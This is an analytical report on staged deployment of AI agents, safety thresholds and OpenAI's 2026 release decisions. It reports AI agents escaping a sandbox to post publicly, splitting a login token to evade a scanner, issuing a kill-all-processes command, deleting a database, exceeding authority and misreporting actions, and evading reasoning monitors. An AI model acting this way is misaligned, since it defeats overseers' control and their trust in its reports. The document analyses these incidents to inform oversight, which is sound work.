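Programmers can check code unusually quickly by compiling it and running tests, which helped coding assistants spread despite their errors. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that most agents have no such fast check. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money.

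Some simple arithmetic shows why the speed of checking matters. Suppose a person takes *T* minutes to do a job and *v* minutes to check the agent's attempt, and redoes the job whenever the attempt is wrong. If the agent fails on a share *p* of jobs, it saves time when

$$v+pT<T\quad\Rightarrow\quad p<1-\frac{v}{T}$$

A programmer who needs 20 minutes to write a function and 2 minutes to check one saves time with an assistant that fails on less than 90% of attempts. A clerk who needs 6 minutes to decide a refund and 4 minutes to check a decision saves time only if the agent fails on less than a third of refunds. Both limits are far looser than the 1 in 1,000 that the retailer set for serious failures.

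The protection disappears if the assistant can act before anyone checks. Rabanser and colleagues mention two such cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A buyer should therefore set the threshold by what the agent can do without approval, whatever the vendor calls the product.

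### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every mistake, and people often don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In settings such as aviation, people have followed an automated system's wrong advice and overlooked problems it failed to flag. Researchers have found the same bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though its size varies with the task, the screen design and whether the person is accountable for the result.

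Experienced users have this problem too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

Reviewers may also see too little to judge an agent's work. An agent can produce the right output through a faulty process, so *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that users need to review how it worked as well as what it produced. A clerk who sees only "refund $40, item damaged" can't tell whether the agent skipped the identity check.

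*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that the retailer can't assess its reviewers from a list of approvals and rejections. If a clerk approves 995 refunds out of 1,000, the agent may be very good or the clerk may have stopped reading them. The survey also cites evidence that people who overestimate their own skill err the other way, relying too little on good advice.

To find out, the retailer could plant wrong decisions in the clerks' queue, with the payments disabled. If clerks catch 45 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, and the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 80%. The retailer should also plant some correct decisions that look odd, to see how often clerks wrongly overrule the agent.

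### Five stages for the refund agent

**Staged release** means allowing use in steps, each with limits and its own acceptance threshold. The retailer can then start with a weaker agent under close supervision and demand more evidence before each increase in freedom. Its plan might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence gained | Move on after | Go back after |
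|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Handle simulated chats, with a copy of the payment system that can't send money | Failures on requests the testers thought of | 299 varied chats without a serious failure | Any serious failure: fix it and restart the count |
| Limited pilot | Draft decisions on real requests, which clerks decide separately | Failures with real customers; the clerks' own failure rate | 628 drafts with at most 2 serious mistakes | A serious mistake of a kind the tests didn't cover |
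| Reviewed use | Pay refunds up to $500 once a clerk approves each one | The failure rate over many requests; the share of mistakes clerks catch | 19,400 requests in which clerks find at most 10 serious mistakes | A week with serious mistakes on over 1% of requests, or clerks catching under 80% of planted mistakes |
| Unattended use in a narrow envelope | Pay refunds up to $50 on orders from the past 30 days | What happens when nobody checks first | Two months in a row with fewer than 5 serious mistakes | A month with 5 or more, or any sign of organised fraud |
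| Expansion | Take on larger refunds, older orders or another language | Whether earlier results carry over | The same evidence for each addition, starting from reviewed use | The same triggers, applied to the addition |

The threshold for starting the pilot is loose. 299 chats without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, which is ten times the limit for unattended use. This is acceptable because the agent's drafts can't move money.

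Clerks shouldn't see the drafts during the pilot, or they may copy them. A supervisor can settle the cases where a clerk and the agent disagree, which also gives the retailer an estimate of the clerks' failure rate to compare with the agent's. In the survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, only 39% of those who answered the relevant question had compared their agent with existing software or human workers.

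Reviewed use takes about two months because the retailer needs 19,400 requests to give a good agent a fair chance of passing. The table allows 10 recorded mistakes, rather than the 12 a perfect count would allow, because the clerks catch only nine mistakes in ten.

By the earlier cost calculation, an agent that fails on 0.1% of requests is worth $3.95 per request with a review, compared with $1 for clerks working alone. The retailer would therefore gain about $59,000 over the 20,000 requests it handled during the two months of collecting evidence. A strict threshold for unattended use needn't delay the first use of an agent, as long as people can review its work at a reasonable cost.

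Suppose 3,000 requests a month qualify for unattended use, and staff check all of them afterwards for the first two months. An agent with half the permitted failure rate would make five or more serious mistakes in about 2% of months, while one with three times the permitted rate would do so in about 95%. Even 30 wrong payments would cost at most $1,500, because the payment system caps each one at $50. After those two months, the retailer could check fewer requests. Some of the interviewed teams use a second model to score each answer, then send the doubtful ones to experts and check a random sample of the rest.

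The retailer should keep the same version of the agent throughout a stage. Some teams in the study run an old model alongside its replacement, because upgrades can break an agent built around the old model. After an update, the retailer could return the agent to reviewed use until it has repeated the affected tests.

Buyers also need to be able to return to an earlier stage. If the retailer dismisses its clerks after two good months, nobody will be left to review the agent's decisions after its fifth mistake, and managers will be tempted to raise the limit to six.

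### OpenAI's pause in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI had to move back a stage. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw it behave in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed.

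In one case, OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions told entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted on GitHub.

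Another time, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. Checks on individual actions could miss this, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence breaks a rule.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

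The pause is good evidence for staging. With a wider release, far more people would have had the model before anyone knew about these behaviors, and OpenAI would have found it harder to withdraw. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gave no failure rates, and it replayed tasks on which the model had already misbehaved, so the replay couldn't show how well the safeguards handle new kinds of misbehavior. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

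The GitHub incident also shows that a test environment isn't always contained. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it, and several later records cited it. The leak gave some programmers a useful trick, but it would have been much worse if the model had posted customers' data. Pan, Hong and Xie cite tests of hacking ability in which agents affected real systems while ordinary safeguards were weakened or off.

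### Harms that staging can't contain

Limiting an agent to a few users limits the damage only if the damage grows with the number of users. A single leak of bank details or dangerous information can be permanent, however small the pilot. An agent with internet access can also harm people outside the pilot, who never agreed to take part.

Rare failures may not appear until the agent is in wide use. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests has an 82% chance of not occurring in the 19,400 requests of reviewed use. If a thousand similar retailers then used the agent, together they would have about 1,200 such failures a year.

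Other harms appear too late for a staged release to catch. If an agent wrongly refuses customers who write in broken English, many of them may shop elsewhere, and the retailer could expand the agent's use before noticing. Fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that pays $50 refunds at one shop, so they may wait until a thousand shops use it and a trick that works at all of them is worth months of effort.

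The retailer needs protections against these harms from the first day, such as a daily cap on refunds and no access to bank details. If there is no such protection against a severe harm, the agent has to meet the strict threshold before anyone uses it, even in a small pilot.

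## Safety thresholds at AI companies and their effect on releases in 2026

Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, have to plan for harms that can't be contained by measures such as a cap on refunds. A frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, or do something dangerous that nobody asked for. Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for deciding when a model needs more safeguards and when to hold it back. In 2026 OpenAI limited, slowed or cancelled the release of three models for safety reasons, so its record is the most direct evidence of how such policies affect release dates.

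### What a capability threshold measures

A **risk tolerance** is the largest acceptable risk, stated as the likelihood of a harm of a given severity, such as HSE's limit on industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. Frontier developers mostly use **capability thresholds** instead, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires extra safeguards. OpenAI has thresholds called High and Critical for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research).

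Some thresholds are fairly precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement. A model would meet it if, for several months, it made advances as big as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. Most companies use vaguer phrases, such as "meaningful uplift", without defining "meaningful".

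Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it, while nobody can observe the yearly rate of a disaster that has never happened. But a dangerous ability shows only that harm is possible. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the likelihood of harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it.

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a serious cyberattack, safeguards stop all but one in a thousand, and a tenth of those who get help succeed. The result is one successful attack every ten years. If ten times as many people ask, it becomes one a year, even though the model and its safeguards have not changed. A company that watched only the model's test scores would miss this increase. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies scores of 10% or less for monitoring outside changes of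 this kind.

A capability threshold also doesn't determine how good the extra safeguards must be. A company could promise, for example, that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) will succeed less than 1% of the time. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set a measurable limit like this.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for a safety margin, because a model may improve after its assessment and testers may fail to bring out its full ability. If a company requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and better tools could add 10 percentage points after release, the company should apply those safeguards at 40%. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out this margin and tend to judge each danger separately, with no clear rule for the total risk. A company that accepted a 1 in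 1,000 chance of disaster a year from each of five independent dangers would be accepting a chance of about 1 in 200 a year overall.

### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Many developers consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found companies using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which baseline is used.

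Baselines that move with each release can also hide a growing danger. Suppose an attacker with ordinary tools has a 1% chance of carrying out some serious attack, and a new model raises this to 1.1%. Its developer can fairly say that the model adds only a tenth of a percentage point. If each of the next nine models adds the same amount to the one before, the chance reaches 2%, double what it was with ordinary tools.

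Competitors' models make an especially unstable baseline, because if one company relaxes its standard, the baseline drops for the others. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a disaster, and Google DeepMind's newer framework lets it justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models.

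Still, marginal risk is worth considering. If criminals can already use an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. The retailer used the same reasoning when it compared its refund agent with its clerks instead of with a perfect worker. But the clerks don't get worse when the retailer accepts a poor agent, whereas each AI company's release changes the baseline for its rivals. A company could therefore use marginal risk for individual decisions and also set an absolute limit that doesn't depend on its rivals.

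The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if less careful ones go ahead. Aviation avoids this problem because the FAA sets one limit for every manufacturer.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. In the table, "risk analysis" covers risk tolerances and thresholds, and "risk treatment" covers safeguards and monitoring.

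| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

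Meta's 22% was the highest score any company received for defining its risk tolerance. Some companies describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. But no company states what probability of such harm it would accept. A developer that would accept a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of thousands of deaths could therefore publish the same definition as one that would accept a 1 in 100 chance.

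The scores measure what companies have promised in public, which may differ from what they do. G42, an Emirati company, outscored Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Rankings also depend on the criteria. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind on these scores, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

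Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against much older ones. Even so, a company that adopted the best practice already in use on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Some frameworks have become weaker. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to mention a doubling of the earlier rate but now mentions only a substantial acceleration. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Neither company clearly justified these changes, according to Stelling and colleagues, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* dates Anthropic's change to February 2026 and summarises its argument that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead.

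### Whether the risks are too uncertain for numbers

Developers can reply that nobody yet knows how to estimate these risks well enough to set numerical limits. Cohere left nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considered the studies of such dangers "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as exploratory and attached no criteria for acceptable risk to them.

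The scores partly support this reply. Even the combined best practice reaches only 39% on risk analysis, which may mean that suitable methods don't exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues add that there is no historical record for estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system, and that an exact-looking number can make an estimate seem more precise than it is. Butler and Finelli found a similar difficulty with aircraft software.

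However, this doesn't explain why companies lack limits on things they can measure. For example, a developer can count how often jailbreaks succeed. By the zero-failure formula, 299 varied attempts without a success would support a 1% limit on the success rate. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so the developer would have to keep repeating the test with new attacks. Improving governance requires even less new science. Internal auditors have long checked risk management in banking and nuclear power, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving them.

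A developer that releases a model accepts some risk, whether or not it has stated how much. Publishing even a wide range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year", would let outsiders ask why the company considered the upper end acceptable and see whether it accepted more risk the following year.

### What OpenAI delayed between June and September

OpenAI's main decisions from June to November 2026 were:

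| Date | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| June | Release GPT-5.6 first as a limited preview | A request from the US government |
| 7 August | Slow the development of Astra | Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | Announce a two-week training pause and keep the largest planned run on hold | Astra's abilities and a security incident in July |
| Early September | Release GPT-6 Astra without its most advanced hacking functions for most users | The same cybersecurity risk |
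| 28 September | Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its authority and misreported its actions |
| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | – |

OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and considered its safeguards sufficient for that level. It therefore seems to have limited the first release because of the government's request rather than its own framework. When OpenAI later released the models more widely, it gave them the same ratings.

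The August delays had two causes. In July, the same month it reported pausing internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI said that models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra, which was still in development, wasn't involved. Then on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity and paused internal work on it that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this could be the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

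OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, without waiting to be sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. This had much the same effect as a safety margin, which developers often leave out of their written policies.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and a significant number of other Astra projects were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

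Monitoring continues to require extra computing after the pause. OpenAI estimated the extra at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, with large differences between projects. The monitored computing is inference, which means running a model rather than training it. If OpenAI had no spare chips, a ten-week project would take twelve weeks if inference used all of its computing, and eleven if inference used half. Monitoring can also interrupt work, because staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

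OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Its original release date was unclear, so the length of any delay is also unclear. Customers also received a restricted product. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security weaknesses. A hospital that couldn't use the model to find weaknesses in its network, for example, would be worse off even if the release was on time.

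GPT-6 Astra did much better than the previous model at staying within its instructions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

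The 0% result, like any test without failures, does not prove that the true failure rate is zero. If it came from 100 attempts, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI also warns in the model's system card, which reports its test results and safeguards, that results can be misleading when a model recognises that it is being tested. The improvement on the 54,000 tasks is more reassuring because they cover a wide range of ordinary work, although it was only a reduction by half.

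### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company had planned to release it in October (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes hopes for a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

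Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

These are failures of reliability, since the model could do the work but sometimes did it in a forbidden way. For the retailer, the equivalent would be an agent that pays a $900 refund on its own and then records that a supervisor approved it. The false record is the worse problem, because without it the weekly review would have caught the payment. A capability threshold wouldn't rule out such an agent, no matter how often it did this.

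Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a simple way to stop standards from slipping, but it can be very strict. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on one test of staying in scope, so a successor could only equal it or do worse. If two equally reliable models each get 100 attempts and there are two failures in total, both will come from the new model about a quarter of the time. A company that cancelled models over such a difference would reject many good ones. Companies should decide in advance how large a decline they will tolerate and run enough tests to detect one of that size.

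Jain has also described a trade-off between keeping a model in scope and "laziness". A model that has learned never to exceed its authority may give up at the first obstacle, even when it has permission to try something else. Suppose more training reduces the share of tasks on which an agent exceeds its authority from 2% to 0.5%, but raises the share on which it gives up needlessly from 5% to 15%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the job:

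| Use | Cost of exceeding authority | Cost of giving up | Average cost per task before | Average cost per task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds | $500 | $5 | $10.25 | $3.25 |
| Drafting code that a programmer checks | $20 | $5 | $0.65 | $0.85 |

The extra training would benefit the retailer but not the programmer. A developer that sells both of them the same model has to choose a balance between exceeding authority and giving up that is wrong for at least one of them, unless customers can adjust it through instructions and permissions. Any limit on how often a model exceeds its authority should therefore come with a limit on how often it gives up, just as the retailer's requirement caps how often its agent may hand a request to staff.

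### How GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same behaviours

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its main findings. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.1 had failed to match, on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 stayed within its authority more reliably, taking fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The results on honest reporting were mixed. In two tests, GPT-6.2 failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but a business that builds its own agent on the model wouldn't automatically have those instructions.

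OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse at a closely related kind of reporting. There may be a good reason for this, since failing to mention a missing file is usually less serious than lying about an unauthorised action, and the second decline may have been smaller or easier to correct. But without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI relaxed that standard.

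Two other results make the similar scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. A model that recognises more tests could keep the same score while behaving worse in ordinary use. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

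OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, and partly solved the problem by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. An outside evaluation, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found that an early variant with its outer biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. The updated variant refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection.

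In this round of testing, the outside testers finished their final report 18 days after they got access to the model and four days before its release. The testing may not have delayed the release if OpenAI was doing other work on the model at the same time.

GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was OpenAI's first public model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI released it anyway because, under its framework, crossing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards but doesn't necessarily prevent release.

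### Anthropic's position

Anthropic didn't announce a similar pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company says its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one.

Outsiders would need evidence to judge whether a company's guardrails work. In the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. Anthropic could pass such a review without showing whether its guardrails work.

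A model may be safe because its safeguards work, or only because it isn't yet capable of causing a catastrophe. A company that tries to build a more capable model every few months can't rely on limited capabilities for long. Each new model would need fresh evidence that it is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, or better evidence that its safeguards work.

### How much delay the standards caused

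If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6.1, customers got their next Astra model between 17 and 47 days late, depending on OpenAI's planned release date in October. This delay is short compared with the 27 months the FDA took to approve a new drug in the late 1960s.

The true delay could be smaller or larger. OpenAI may have been planning to release GPT-6.2 in November anyway, in which case the cancellation removed an intermediate version without delaying the next one. SecureBio started testing GPT-6.2 on 26 October, only 28 days after the cancellation, which suggests that much of the work was already done by then. But engineers who spent October fixing the faults in GPT-6.1 might otherwise have finished GPT-6.2 sooner.

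OpenAI still released other models after the cancellation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) describes updates to two smaller models on 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Many customers could therefore get a newer model during the wait, but not a new version of the most capable one.

It is even harder to estimate how much the August pause delayed releases. Two weeks without one kind of training might postpone a release by less than two weeks if staff do other necessary work in the meantime, or by more if restarting is difficult. The large run that OpenAI put on hold may affect a model it hasn't announced. It is also unclear how much of the pause was due to the capability threshold, since a company with no framework might also have paused training after its models broke into another company's systems.

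OpenAI's record cannot show how standards affect developers in general. Companies that announced no delay might have had safer models, lower standards or undisclosed delays. To distinguish between these explanations, developers could record an expected release date for every model before its safety tests begin, then later publish the actual date and the reasons for any change. Delays among models that passed their tests the first time would show how much dates slip for ordinary reasons, and the additional delay among models that failed would be a rough estimate of the delay caused by the standard.

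We also can't tell from release dates alone whether businesses lost much useful work by not having GPT-6.1 in October. Those that would have let it act alone straight away lost several weeks of its help, but avoided anything it would have done without permission. For businesses that would have checked all its work until they trusted it, checking an agent that misreported its own actions might have taken more time than the agent saved.

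## Commercial pressure, capability milestones and outside checks

A developer that holds a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, gives its rivals time to reach the next milestone first. Investors, customers and job applicants can't inspect a company's unreleased models, so they judge the company partly by its published records. Some contracts have also tied payments to a milestone. A company therefore gains from announcing a milestone early and from choosing a measure by which it has already reached that milestone.

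Anthropic boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse.

Caution can attract people too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. According to Amodei, those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after that essay announced a delay in training the next model. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently don't punish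 every delay.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. When the organisation ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later a model scored 100%, or 70.3%, depending on the software around it:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
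|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second uses ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The standard set-up lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to keep. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It made the test easier for GPT-6 Astra and reduced the cost from $26,000 to $19,000, because the model could reuse its earlier work.

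An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* defends the adapted set-up on the grounds that it matches how OpenAI trains its models and how customers use them in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without special settings for each company makes comparisons fair.

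Both positions are reasonable, because a researcher comparing models from several companies needs to test them all under the same conditions, while a buyer needs the score for the software it will use. If the retailer runs its refund agent on a system that discards the model's reasoning between requests, the 99.9% is a poor guide to the agent's reliability.

The choice mattered because OpenAI used the higher score, 99.9%, to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, so anyone could check them, but a headline would usually include only one.

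The number of attempts can also change a score. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of working out how compiled software functions. This is a pass@k score, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 70% of the time would get about the same score but would succeed on all four attempts only 24% of the time. The score is more relevant to an attacker, who can keep trying, than to the retailer.

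### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest it had published at the time, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. At 80% success, the model's horizon was only 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

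A company could therefore advertise a model that does half a day's work, and a rival could answer that it isn't dependable for half an hour. The curve has roughly the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the task length and *h* is the 50% horizon. The two published figures imply that β is about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, Claude Opus 4.5 would be 95% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes, and 99% reliable on tasks of about seven seconds. Nobody should take those last two figures literally, because they stretch the curve far beyond the 80% level. But they show how much a time horizon can shrink when someone asks for the reliability that a business would want.

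If the model had made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. It was 27 minutes, which suggests that the model fails some short tasks for reasons other than length. A buyer would therefore do better to find out which kinds of task the model fails than to limit it to short ones.

Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. Small samples were already a problem in the original task set, which *How to game the METR plot* points out had only 14 tasks that took a person between one and four hours, so one more success would raise the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an updated set and says that METR is working to measure longer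 tasks.

*METR Time Horizons* suggests that the 80% horizon is the more useful figure when users can't easily check the work or when failure would have serious consequences.

### A record that most clients would reject

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, almost double the next best score in its table.

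This is very rapid progress, but about 59 projects in 100 still fall below a professional's standard. By the earlier formula for assistants, a client who redoes every failed project saves time only if checking takes less than 41% as long as doing the work, or about 8 hours for a 20-hour project. A client can probably judge an animation in a few minutes, but checking a complicated financial model might take as long as building one.

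### The case for announcing a first success

A single success can still be important news. A mathematician needs a correct proof only once, so the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's geometry conjecture didn't have to succeed in nine attempts out of ten. The same is true of any job where people can easily recognise a good answer.

First successes also give people time to prepare. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. If Anthropic had waited until its models could break encryption reliably, the group would have started much too late.

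Past scores suggest that people should take weak early results seriously. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. So it is reasonable for companies to announce a first success, as long as they also give the success rate, the number of attempts and the set-up. Without these details, customers may mistake a demonstration for a product they can leave unattended.

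### What counts as artificial general intelligence

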